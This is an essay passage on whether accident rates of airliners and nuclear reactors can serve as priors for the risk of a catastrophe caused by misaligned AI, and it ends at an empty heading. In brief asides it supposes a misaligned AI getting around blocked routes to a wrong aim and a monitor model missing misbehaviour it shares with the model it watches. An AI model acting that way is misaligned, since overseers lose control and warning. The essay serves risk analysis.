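# Accident rates of past technologies as priors for AI catastrophe

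## How an accident rate becomes a prior

Accident records of older technologies are among the few hard numbers people use to judge how dangerous artificial intelligence might be. Airlines, nuclear regulators, dam engineers and chemical companies have counted accidents for decades. Their counts give some idea of how often a new technology produces disasters, and how that rate changes as its operators gain experience. Some forecasters use the counts as a starting estimate for the chance of an AI catastrophe, while others think they have no bearing on AI.

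The chance in question is that misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, causes a global catastrophe. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control over humanity's future. A dam collapse that drowns a town is a major disaster, which causes many deaths or very large damage but stays within one place or region. No accident with an airliner, reactor, dam or chemical plant has ever exceeded that scale.

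To estimate how likely a new customer is to crash, a car insurer looks at other drivers in the same city. Those drivers are the *reference class*, the set of past cases to which the new case supposedly belongs. The share of them who crash in a year is the *base rate*. To calculate it, the insurer needs the number of crashes and the *exposure*, the amount of activity in which crashes could have happened, such as driver-years or miles. Accidents divided by exposure give the *accident rate*. The insurer's estimate for the new customer, before considering her age or her car, is the *prior*. The insurer then raises or lowers that estimate based on evidence about her. The example comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which goes on to deny that an AI catastrophe has any reference class.

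Accident counts are misleading unless they are adjusted for exposure, such as the number of flights. *Fatal Accidents*, a page of Airbus' safety statistics, recommends rates over yearly totals for this reason. Air traffic has grown so much that the same number of crashes would imply a far lower risk per flight in 2025 than in 1965.

### Broken parts and wrong aims

A cracked turbine blade or a valve that sticks open does harm because it fails to do its job. If an operator shuts a second valve further down the pipe, the stuck valve can't work around it. Misaligned AI would do harm by pursuing the wrong aim effectively, and if one route to that aim is blocked, a capable system may look for another. Better engineering makes a valve safer, but an AI system with a wrong aim could become more dangerous as it becomes more competent.

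In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured a similar distinction by splitting a model's errors on a task into bias, the error that recurs on every attempt, and variance, the scatter between attempts. The errors should be mostly bias if the model consistently pursues a wrong aim, and mostly variance if it is incoherent. How the balance changed with model size depended on the experiment, and they doubt that size alone will eliminate the variance. They expect that AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely.

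If this is right, the old accident records fit AI better than one might have guessed. But even if a system is "less likely" to competently pursue a wrong aim, a single one that does might be enough to cause a catastrophe. It is an open question whether we can estimate the chance of that from how often parts break, and all the numbers that follow depend on the answer.

### Estimating what has never happened

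AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and neither have airliners or dams. The observed rate is therefore zero for all three, however many trials we count, but hardly anyone thinks this proves that such a catastrophe is impossible.

Engineers have a standard way round this. Kelly and Smith (2011), in *Bayesian Inference for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recall how one of them first came across it, in a procedure for estimating how often equipment fails on demand. He expected to see failures divided by demands. What he found, with k for the number of events and n for the number of trials, was

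(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

Senior colleagues told him that this came from "performing a Bayesian update of a noninformative prior", but he didn't find that explanation helpful.

What they meant is fairly simple. Before counting anything, the analyst spreads belief over every possible value of the true probability p, from 0 to 1. The Beta distribution is a handy family of curves for doing so. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). One can think of a as events, and of b as non-events, that the analyst pretends to have seen already. Real observations then add to the pretended ones. After k events in n trials, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its average is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Set a and b to 0.5 each and the formula above drops out. (Statisticians call the starting distribution a prior too. It comes before the count, whereas the prior for AI comes after the count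 and before any evidence about AI in particular.)

If 100 trials produce no events, the formula gives 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. Another analyst might start from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of p as equally likely. The estimate is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/102, or about 1%. The first estimate uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. Someone who knows nothing about p can defend either prior, and with no events to count, the choice between them changes the estimate by a factor of about two.

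A record with no accidents also puts an upper bound on the true chance of one. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical studies, derives this bound. If p is the chance of an accident in each trial, the chance of n trials without an accident is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.95% for 100 trials. If p were that high, 100 trials in a row would still pass without an accident one time in twenty. When n is above about 30, 3/n is a good enough approximation.

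Drug regulators require the shortcut for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can lead them to list a side effect as more common than it is. Readers expect an estimate and can mistake an upper bound for one. The same can happen with AI, where readers might take "the record cannot rule out 3%" to mean "the chance is 3%", which is a much stronger claim.

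When the event has not occurred in n trials and n is large, the three methods give approximately 0.5/n, 1/n and 3/n. The choice of method therefore changes the result by at most a factor of six. What the analyst counts as a trial can change it by a factor of millions, because that determines n.

### Per flight, per year, per invention

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), put the rate for 2021 to 2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, with nearly 40 million flights a year. If p is the chance of a fatal accident on a single flight, the chance of at least one in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A fleet-year in the table is one year of flying by all the world's airliners. The last row holds today's rate and traffic fixed for fifty years, which is unrealistic but harmless here.

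| Unit | Fatal accidents expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One flight | 0.00000018 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| One fleet-year | about 7 | 99.9% |
| The airliner as a technology, over 50 years | about 360 | practically certain |

The middle row agrees with IATA's counts of seven fatal accidents in 2024 and eight in 2025. A passenger who takes twenty flights a year for fifty years faces a risk of about 1 in 5,600. All of these figures follow from the same accident rate, which is low enough to make flying extremely safe for each passenger, even though it is almost certain that some people will die in accidents this year.

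The AI question is about a technology as a whole, namely whether misaligned AI will cause a global catastrophe, ever or by some date. Someone could quote one in 5.6 million to calm people about AI, or the certainty of some fatal crash to alarm them, but these figures differ mostly because one is per flight and the other covers all flights. The conversion between them also doesn't carry over easily to AI. It assumes that p stays the same and that flights' outcomes are independent, which is reasonable for airliners over a few years. Independence is a less reasonable assumption for copies of one AI model, because they share the model's faults.

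The event counted so far has been a fatal accident. Airliners have never caused a global catastrophe, so the estimate for that event depends almost entirely on what counts as a trial. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers the 67 years from 1959 to 2025. If each year is a trial, the 0.5 formula gives 0.5/68, or 0.7% a year. If the jet airliner is one invention, and therefore one trial, the formula gives 0.5/2, or 25%. Both estimates are far too high because a plane crash cannot kill a large share of humanity, and the formula uses only the number of trials and catastrophes.

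A single invention provides too little data to estimate a risk per technology, so people who want such a figure pool many inventions. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's collection of rough priors for superhuman AI, lists the historic inventions for which one could have told a story ending in something like human extinction. None of them ended that way. Counting each invention as a trial gave about a 0.6% chance of extinction within fifty years of a new threatening invention. Grouping the same inventions into fairly distinct categories, and counting each category as a trial, raised the estimate about eightfold, to 5%. The formula implies roughly 81 trials in the first case and 9 in the second.

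The starting distribution also matters a great deal when there are so few trials. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the result as something like an upper limit, because the method starts from a 50% chance of extinction and ignores everything else, including the hundreds of thousands of years humans have already survived. Extinction is also narrower than global catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

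The prior also depends on the period it covers. A constant 1% annual chance comes to 9.6% over ten years and 39.5% over fifty. Freitas-Groff gives separate estimates for ten years, for fifty, and for the arrival of the technology as a single event. The number of systems matters too. Giving every AI company, patent or publication its own independent risk produced estimates ten to a hundred times higher than asking only whether anyone builds superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff concedes that independence is unrealistic here, but a prior for "AI" still means little until someone specifies how many systems and years it covers.

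### Rates that fall with experience

Accident rates usually fall as engineers, operators and regulators gain experience, and a plot of that fall is called a *learning curve*. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal accidents in commercial jets has dropped steadily even as traffic grew, and new generations of aircraft were a key reason.

This makes the average over a technology's whole life a poor guide to the rate at any particular time. Suppose a new kind of vehicle has 40 accidents in each of its first three decades, while use grows from 1 million trips in the first decade to 10 million in the second and 100 million in the third. The rate falls from 40 per million trips to 4 and then to 0.4, so no single average can fit all three decades. The lifetime average is 120 accidents in 111 million trips, or about 1.1 per million, which is 37 times too low for the first decade and nearly three times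 too high for the third. Averaging the three decades' rates equally gives 14.8 per million, which is nearly three times too low for the first decade and 37 times too high for the third.

For near-term AI risk, the early years of other technologies seem more relevant than the later ones, but they also have the least data. In the example, the first decade accounts for less than 1% of all trips. The accident rate also falls partly because people investigate each crash and change the next machine. After a global catastrophe, there may be nobody able to do that, so AI developers would have to learn from smaller accidents, if any come first.

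Single machines follow a different pattern. Reliability engineers such as Kelly and Smith use the "bathtub curve", in which a component tends to fail early from a defect or late from wear, and less often in between. So a particular old dam can get more dangerous every year even as newly built dams get safer from one decade to the next.

### Which cases count as similar

The main argument for starting from base rates, even though much depends on these choices, comes from psychology. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view. People who take the outside view ignore the details of the case and look at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely to produce a realistic estimate when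 both were applied with equal skill.

*Beware the 'inside view'* gives the best-known illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own experience on a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, the members privately wrote down how long they still needed, and every estimate fell between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years. The team finished eight years later. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence. He claims only that a base rate tells you roughly where the answer lies, provided that "the reference class is properly chosen".

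In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner conclude that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it for the case at hand. Tetlock has spent decades measuring the accuracy of forecasters.

Kahneman's proviso is hard to satisfy because every event belongs to many classes. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015. It could be classed with failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements, or forced currency conversions, and each class has its own base rate. An AI catastrophe could be classed with industrial accidents, threatening inventions, or the arrival of a more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff's priors for human extinction by 2070, drawn from such classes, range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

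*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past accident rates can't provide a usable probability of AI catastrophe. A base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. The resemblance is closest for coin tosses. For car accidents, a different set of past drivers might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The resemblance is much weaker in geopolitics and weaker still for AI catastrophe, because accidents with mass deaths don't show whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

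Freitas-Groff discusses this complaint as "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers with the class it prefers, and thinks the complaint is overdone. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of results at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. That seems right, though it makes the base rate more a tool for exposing assumptions than a measurement. The essay's test of likeness is also harder to meet for some uses than for others. Chemical plants may be a fair guide to how often AI companies will ignore warnings, but they are a much weaker guide to what an AI system with its own aims would do.

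## Accident counts for airliners

The jet airliner has the best safety record and the largest exposure of all the technologies in these comparisons. Boeing counts 2,219 accidents, 645 of them fatal, in about 998 million departures from 1959 to 2025. That is 0.65 fatal accidents per million departures, or one in about 1.5 million.

The last ten years were much safer. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, and its accident totals and rates for seven world regions imply about 285 million departures. The recent rate is therefore about 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, or one in 9 million. Using the lifetime average to predict next year's rate would probably give a figure about six times too high. The share of accidents that kill someone has also fallen, from 29% over the whole period to 10% in the last decade.

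Some of the counts are small even with this much flying. Airlines based in Western and Central Africa had no fatal jet accidents in those ten years, but they made only about half a million departures. The 3/n rule therefore gives an upper bound of nearly 6 fatal accidents per million departures, more than fifty times the world rate. These airlines had 12 accidents in total. If one in ten had been fatal, as in the rest of the world, we would expect about one fatal accident, so having none is not very surprising.

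### Four counts of one year

Airliners had three, four or eight fatal accidents in 2025, depending on the source. Boeing, IATA, Airbus and ICAO (the United Nations agency for civil aviation) all publish yearly counts. Airbus' count appears in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*.

| Source | Flights covered | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents per million |
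|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Jets above 27,216 kg, except Soviet, Russian and Chinese models | 3 | 33.1 | 0.09 |
| Airbus | Jets for more than 40 passengers, revenue flights only | 3 | 35.2 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aircraft above 5,700 kg | 4 | 38 | 0.11 |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | 8 | 38.7 | 0.21 |

Most of the gap between IATA's figures and those of Boeing and Airbus arises because the two manufacturers count only jets, while IATA also counts turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines. Turboprops made only about a tenth of the flights in IATA's data but had four of the eight fatal accidents. IATA's figures imply about 1.1 fatal accidents per million turboprop flights in 2025, compared with 0.11 for jets.

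The manufacturers also leave out hostile acts and any crash whose cause investigators have yet to classify, which for now includes Air India 171. ICAO counts that crash, which killed 260 people according to the Flight Safety Foundation, so it reports 387 deaths for 2025, while the three accidents Boeing counts killed 83 people. Boeing can add such crashes later. Its latest edition includes a 2016 EgyptAir crash that investigators only recently reclassified from "unknown" to "fire". The most recent years in the series may therefore look slightly safer than they will once the investigations end.

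Boeing's 0.09 and ICAO's 0.11 are similar partly by coincidence. Two of Boeing's three fatal accidents were charter cargo flights, which ICAO's count of scheduled traffic should exclude, and ICAO's four include at least one that Boeing leaves out.

The definition of "accident" varies even more than that of "fatal accident". Boeing counts 36 accidents for 2025, IATA 51 and ICAO 85. IATA requires damage above $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar figure for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies, which hides some of the improvement in safety.

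There were so few fatal accidents in the year that one more would have raised Boeing's rate by a third. A longer average is a better basis for a prior, but it still depends on the definitions used. Boeing's ten-year rate is about 0.11 per million, and IATA's five-year rate is about 0.18.

### Before the jets

Boeing's series starts decades after the first airlines, so it omits the most dangerous period of commercial flying. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, reports 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, roughly one per million miles flown. In 1960, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, US airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1.13 billion miles, or one per 66 million. From 1997 to 2000 they had 10 in 28 billion miles, or one per 2.8 billion.

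On these figures, flying became about 66 times safer per mile in the three decades before jets took over, and about 42 times safer in the four decades after that. The comparison is rough, because the 1929 count may cover a different mix of operators. The rate per mile would also have fallen as flights grew longer, even if landings had stayed just as dangerous. Cruising takes up 57% of a typical short flight but accounts for 10% of fatal accidents, while landing takes up 1% of the time and accounts for 35%. Boeing prefers to measure exposure by departures, because accidents follow the number of departures more closely than the hours flown.

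Passenger deaths fell over the same period. US airlines had 2.2 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in 1945, according to *Safety Record* (1946), a newspaper item. By 1958 the figure for scheduled flights was 0.38. It nearly doubled to 0.73 in 1959, when jets were new, but Time (1960) reported that no scheduled jet had a fatal accident that year. That record made early jets look safer than they were. In Boeing's data, the jet models that have since left service, including most of the early ones, had about 3 crashes per million departures that both destroyed the aircraft and killed someone. That is nearly thirty times today's rate for all fatal accidents.

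After the first jet decade the fall was remarkably steady. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated a passenger's chance of dying per boarding. This is a better measure of personal risk than a count of fatal accidents, in which, as Flight Safety Foundation authors complain, a crash that kills one passenger out of 300 weighs as much as one that kills everybody. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* gives their results:

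| Period | Chance of dying per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade and ended up 39 times lower. In MIT News, Barnett compares this decline to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer chips' power.

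The choice of starting point can exaggerate such a trend. In the late 1990s the US regulator, the FAA, set out to cut the death rate on US airlines by 80% from its 1994–96 level. NEXTOR (2019), a group of aviation researchers, put the risk per flight at 1 in 2.9 million for those years and 1 in 56 million for 2007–15, a fall of 95%. But the baseline years were unusually bad. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted 787 deaths in 1994–96, compared with 123 in the four years before and 113 in the four years after. Much of the improvement would have appeared once the bad luck ended, whatever the FAA did.

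The early years of airliners seem a better guide to near-term AI than recent years, and their accident rates were much higher. The US rate per mile in 1929 was almost three thousand times the rate around 2000.

### New aircraft or better flying

Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology and gives each a ten-year average. The averages end in different years because Airbus stops plotting a generation once those jets make too few flights.

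| Generation | In service from | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 | 2025 |

The fall from 2.45 to 0.04 reflects more than four decades of better training, airports and air traffic control, as well as better designs. Only generations 3 and 4 have averages for the same years, and generation 3's rate is about three and a half times generation 4's. Different airlines may fly the two generations, which could account for some of that difference. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025, while even the latest version of the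 Boeing 737 is counted in generation 3.

One can estimate the effect of fleet renewal by holding each generation's rate at its value in the table and changing only the mix of flights. In 2005 about 10% of flights were on generation 2 aircraft, 68% on generation 3 and 22% on generation 4. By 2025 the shares were roughly zero, 41% and 59%. This change alone would cut the rate from 0.22 to 0.08 per million, or about 62%. Airbus' actual rate fell from 0.39 to 0.09, or 77%. Renewal could therefore explain most of the recent improvement, though the actual fall compares only two single years. Most of the calculated effect comes from retiring generation 2 aircraft, whose high rate in their last years may partly reflect who was still flying them.

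An aircraft design's accident rate seems to depend heavily on who flies and maintains it. NEXTOR put the risk of death per boarding in 2008–15 at 1 in 20 million in rich countries and 1 in 1 million in the least developed ones, although airlines in both groups buy from much the same manufacturers. An earlier paper, *Airline Safety*, found that the established US domestic airlines became about ten times safer between the early 1960s and 1977–86. It concluded that the safety of US jet travel as a whole would probably have improved more if deregulation hadn't brought in new jet airlines.

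### Why crashes became rarer

The clearest case of a technical fix is for crashes in which the crew unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground. Terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and sound an alarm if a collision is likely. According to Airbus, the share of flights with such systems and modern navigation computers grew from 68% to 99% over twenty years, and the rate of fatal crashes of this kind fell by 94%. If these crashes happened only on flights without the equipment, cutting the share of such flights from 32% to 1% would have reduced the rate by 97%, which is close to the actual fall.

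Fly-by-wire has a similar record against another kind of crash, in which the pilots lose control in flight. A computer relays the pilot's commands and can block those that would take the aircraft beyond safe limits. By Airbus' count, generation 4 aircraft had no fatal accidents of this type in the last decade. Loss of control still caused 32% of all fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025, more than any other category.

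Training also changed. In the 1970s the industry began to treat human error as something it could design against, and in the 1980s crew resource management became standard practice. It teaches pilots to share information and speak up when a captain makes a mistake.

All of this depends on the habit of investigating. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the country where an accident happens must investigate it and publish the findings, so that airlines everywhere can learn from it. Airlines also study near misses, the subject of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*. Events that kill nobody provide much more data than fatal accidents do. Boeing counts about nine nonfatal accidents for every fatal one in the last decade, and that excludes every near miss that caused neither serious injury nor substantial damage.

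The contribution of accident investigation is harder to estimate. IATA found that countries had met their obligations to complete reports for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19%, and the highest accident rate. But the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had the highest completion rate, 81%, and an accident rate well above the world average. Airlines can use findings from other countries, so a region that completes more reports is not necessarily safer.

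### Designs that change slowly

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, thinks these explanations miss something. He argues in *Rational Accidents* that the limits of tests and models should make the reliability of airliners impossible to achieve. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) sets out the reasoning in more detail.

Regulators want each safety-critical system in an airliner to run for more than a billion hours, on average, between failures. To show this by testing, engineers would have to run one copy for about 114,000 years. Instead, they test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two independent copies have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. But the copies are never perfectly independent. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird strike on one engine makes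 a strike on the other more likely. At failure rates this low, even a slight mistake about how failures are linked makes the calculation badly wrong.

Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer argues that regulators really rely on how earlier, very similar aircraft performed over millions of flights, rather than on the calculations. They assume that a slightly different aircraft will do about as well. Manufacturers keep the differences small. They waited until air forces had used fly-by-wire and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. When something fails, they find out why and correct that detail, which is how airliners came to have oval windows after the Comet crashes of the 1950s. Many of these lessons are so specific that they become useless if the design changes much.

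If Downer is right, aviation has slowly learned how to make one kind of complex machine safe, and anyone building a very different machine must start almost from the beginning. This would make the modern airliner's accident rate a poor prior for AI, whose developers release new models every few months. Successive models share many methods, so some experience carries over, but nobody has an established way to tell how much.

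Downer's main test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that broke with almost every convention of its day. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, or 20 per million, while Boeing's figures imply an average of 0.86 fatal accidents per million departures for all jets before 2016. But Concorde's rate rests on one event, and an aircraft with the average rate would still have about a 4% chance of at least one fatal crash in 50,000 flights. Concorde was probably more dangerous than other jets, but the evidence is weaker than "20 per million" suggests, especially since Concorde became an example because it crashed.

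The Boeing 737 provides a test with far more flights. Boeing has revised the same basic aircraft three times. The rate of crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone was 0.87 per million departures for the original version, 0.27 for the second and 0.08 for the third. This decline is what one would expect if engineers keep refining a stable design, although each version also flew in a safer period than the last. The fourth version, the 737 MAX, stands at 0.27 after two crashes in which new control software played a part. A design that looks nearly unchanged can still contain one new feature that greatly affects its safety. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* (Downer) presents this as a limit on regulation, because the rules can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications but can never define exactly what a light modification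 is.

The Airbus A320 is harder to reconcile with Downer's theory. It brought fly-by-wire to airliners in 1988, and its original family has a rate of 0.07, about the same as the third generation of the 737. Downer can reply that military aircraft had already tested the technology. He says something similar about composite materials, which many aviation engineers regard as a radical innovation. But if every new technology that works counts as a cautious step, and Concorde counts as a reckless one, the theory could explain any result. To avoid this, it would need a measure of how new a design is that doesn't depend on the aircraft's later safety record.

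Slow design change may explain why airliners so rarely break, but Airbus attributes only 5% of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025 to the failure of a system or component. Most of the fall in the accident rate must therefore have come from preventing accidents with other causes.

Downer's article on the door plug raises a different problem with using the current rate as a forecast. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had failed to install several bolts. Nobody died, so it does not count as a fatal accident. Downer reads it as a sign that Boeing has become less willing to make the costly choices on which its safety record depended. The effects of such a change build up slowly, so the accident rate can stay low for years after the change begins.

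## Reactor accidents counted and reactor accidents predicted

Airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, so analysts can estimate their risk by counting crashes. Nuclear power has far less exposure, with about 20,800 reactor-years worldwide (a reactor-year is one power reactor operating for one year). Reactor cores have suffered serious damage between four and eleven times, depending on who counts. Regulators wanted a risk figure long before there were many reactor-years or accidents to count, so engineers calculated one. Reactors therefore offer a rare chance to compare experts' predictions of disaster with what later happened. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe today also have no accident record to count from.

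### How engineers calculate the risk

The method is *probabilistic safety assessment* (PSA), which Americans call probabilistic risk assessment. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Most assessments stop at core damage, in which the fuel overheats so badly that material escaping from it could endanger the public. The main result is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year. Others go on to estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

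The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* begins with a list of *initiating events*, such as a broken cooling pipe or the loss of outside electricity, and an estimate of how often each one happens. For each initiating event, the analyst draws an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safety system works or fails. Each path through the tree ends with either a safe reactor or core damage. The analyst then uses a *fault tree* to break each system's failure down into failures of its parts. If any one of several unlikely faults would disable the system, the probability of failure is roughly the sum of their probabilities. If all of them have to happen, and they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Finally, the NRC adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

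Suppose a plant loses outside power once in twenty years on average. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling pumps need electricity from either of two diesel generators. A generator fails if its engine won't start (1 in 100), its battery is flat (1 in 200) or its switch sticks (1 in 200), for a total probability of about 0.02. The chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The crew then has a few hours to restore power, and we assume they fail one time in ten. This sequence would occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 per reactor-year, or once in 500,000 reactor-years.

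The generators may not fail independently, just as one flock of birds can disable both of a plane's engines. Contaminated fuel or a flood could disable both generators, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. The table adds a shared cause that disables every generator on one occasion in 1,000.

| Generators | Core damage if failures are independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 500,000 reactor-years | 1 in 143,000 |
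| Three | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 198,000 |

Adding a third generator makes this path 50 times less likely if failures are independent, but only 1.4 times less likely with the shared cause, because the shared cause then accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

Risk estimates can be far wrong when they assume that failures are independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) reports that General Electric concluded in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of catastrophic failure. The company assumed that each of three main subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, then multiplied the three probabilities as if the failures were independent. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake when using one model to monitor another. If both come from similar training, the monitor may miss exactly the cases in which the first model misbehaves.

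### Fifty years of estimates

WASH-1400, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first full PSA of nuclear power plants. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980. It also changed what engineers worried about. It found that small breaks could contribute more to the total risk than the break of a large cooling pipe, which designers had concentrated on, and that human error and common-cause failures mattered a great deal.

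After a critical review, the NRC announced in 1978 that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable. Regulators nevertheless kept using the study's method, PSA, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and its scope grew. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led analysts to model fires in detail. A French study later showed that a reactor can, under some conditions, be about as dangerous when shut down as at full power.

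Earlier calculations had treated each of these added risks lightly or left it out. The estimates for individual parts have proved much more accurate. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates in PSAs generally agree with operating experience, and that early analysts overestimated how often initiating events would occur. The weak points seem to be missing scenarios and the treatment of links between failures.

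*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) reports that for most existing plants with light-water reactors, the most common type, a PSA gives a core damage frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 reactor-years. The estimates that Siu and colleagues collected for 61 American reactors ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250,000, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. WASH-1400 gave the same figure, but this is mostly a coincidence, because it left out earthquakes and most fires and floods.

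Estimated accident rates for new designs run from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million reactor-years. The maker of the EPR, a French design, claimed about 1 in 1.4 million. By the 3/n rule, confirming this from experience alone would take more than 4 million reactor-years without an accident, or about ten thousand years of running as many reactors as the world has today. Experience can contradict an estimate much sooner, as in an aviation case Raju mentions. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries of its new 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000.

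### Four meltdowns or eleven

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, several researchers divided the number of core accidents by the reactor-years so far. The physicist Thomas Cochran's count comes from Siu and colleagues. The others come from Raju, from Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, and from Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*

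| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | 1,450 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |

The two longest lists include experimental reactors from the 1950s and 1960s. Raju tries to count only commercial power reactors, as do Rose and Sweeting, but they still disagree about which accidents qualify. Raju includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany that Rose and Sweeting leave out, but omits one at Chapelcross in Scotland that they include. The IAEA, the United Nations' atomic energy agency, publishes no full list that could settle the disagreement.

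Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Cochran and Raju count three accidents, because each reactor also adds its own years to the total years of operation. Rose and Sweeting count one, because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Three is the better number for predicting how many reactors will be destroyed, but one is better for judging how much evidence there is about the accident rate, since the three meltdowns were not independent.

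Rose and Sweeting also calculate how far chance could have shifted their estimate. The probability of four or more accidents would be 2.5% if the expected number over the whole period were 1.09, and the probability of four or fewer would be 2.5% if it were 10.24. The resulting 95% confidence interval is one accident per 13,548 reactor-years to one per 1,442, which covers every other estimate in the table except Cochran's.

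These counts stop around 2012. The world's reactors had accumulated more than 19,170 reactor-years by the end of 2021, according to DevelopmentAid's *Amid global crises, nuclear power provides energy security with increased electricity generation*, which repeats IAEA data. The German safety organisation GRS counts 415 reactors in operation, and adding 415 reactor-years for each of the next four years gives about 20,800 by the end of 2025. There have been no more core melts, so Rose and Sweeting's four accidents now imply a rate of 1 in 5,200 reactor-years, with an interval from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 19,000. Cochran's eleven imply 1 in 1,900.

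The table shows how likely the accident record would be if the PSA results were right on average, assuming that accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate. Raju's list has six accidents, counting Fukushima as one accident.

| True rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,800 reactor-years | Chance of four or more | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.1 | 16% | 2% |
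| 1 in 20,000 | 1.0 | 2% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 11 million |

The highest meltdown rates estimated by PSAs fit the record if there were four accidents, but look doubtful if there were six. The lowest estimates for existing plants fit neither count. If there were four accidents, reactors have melted down about four times as often as WASH-1400 estimated and about 19 times as often as a rate of 1 in 100,000 would imply.

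### Whether this refutes the calculations

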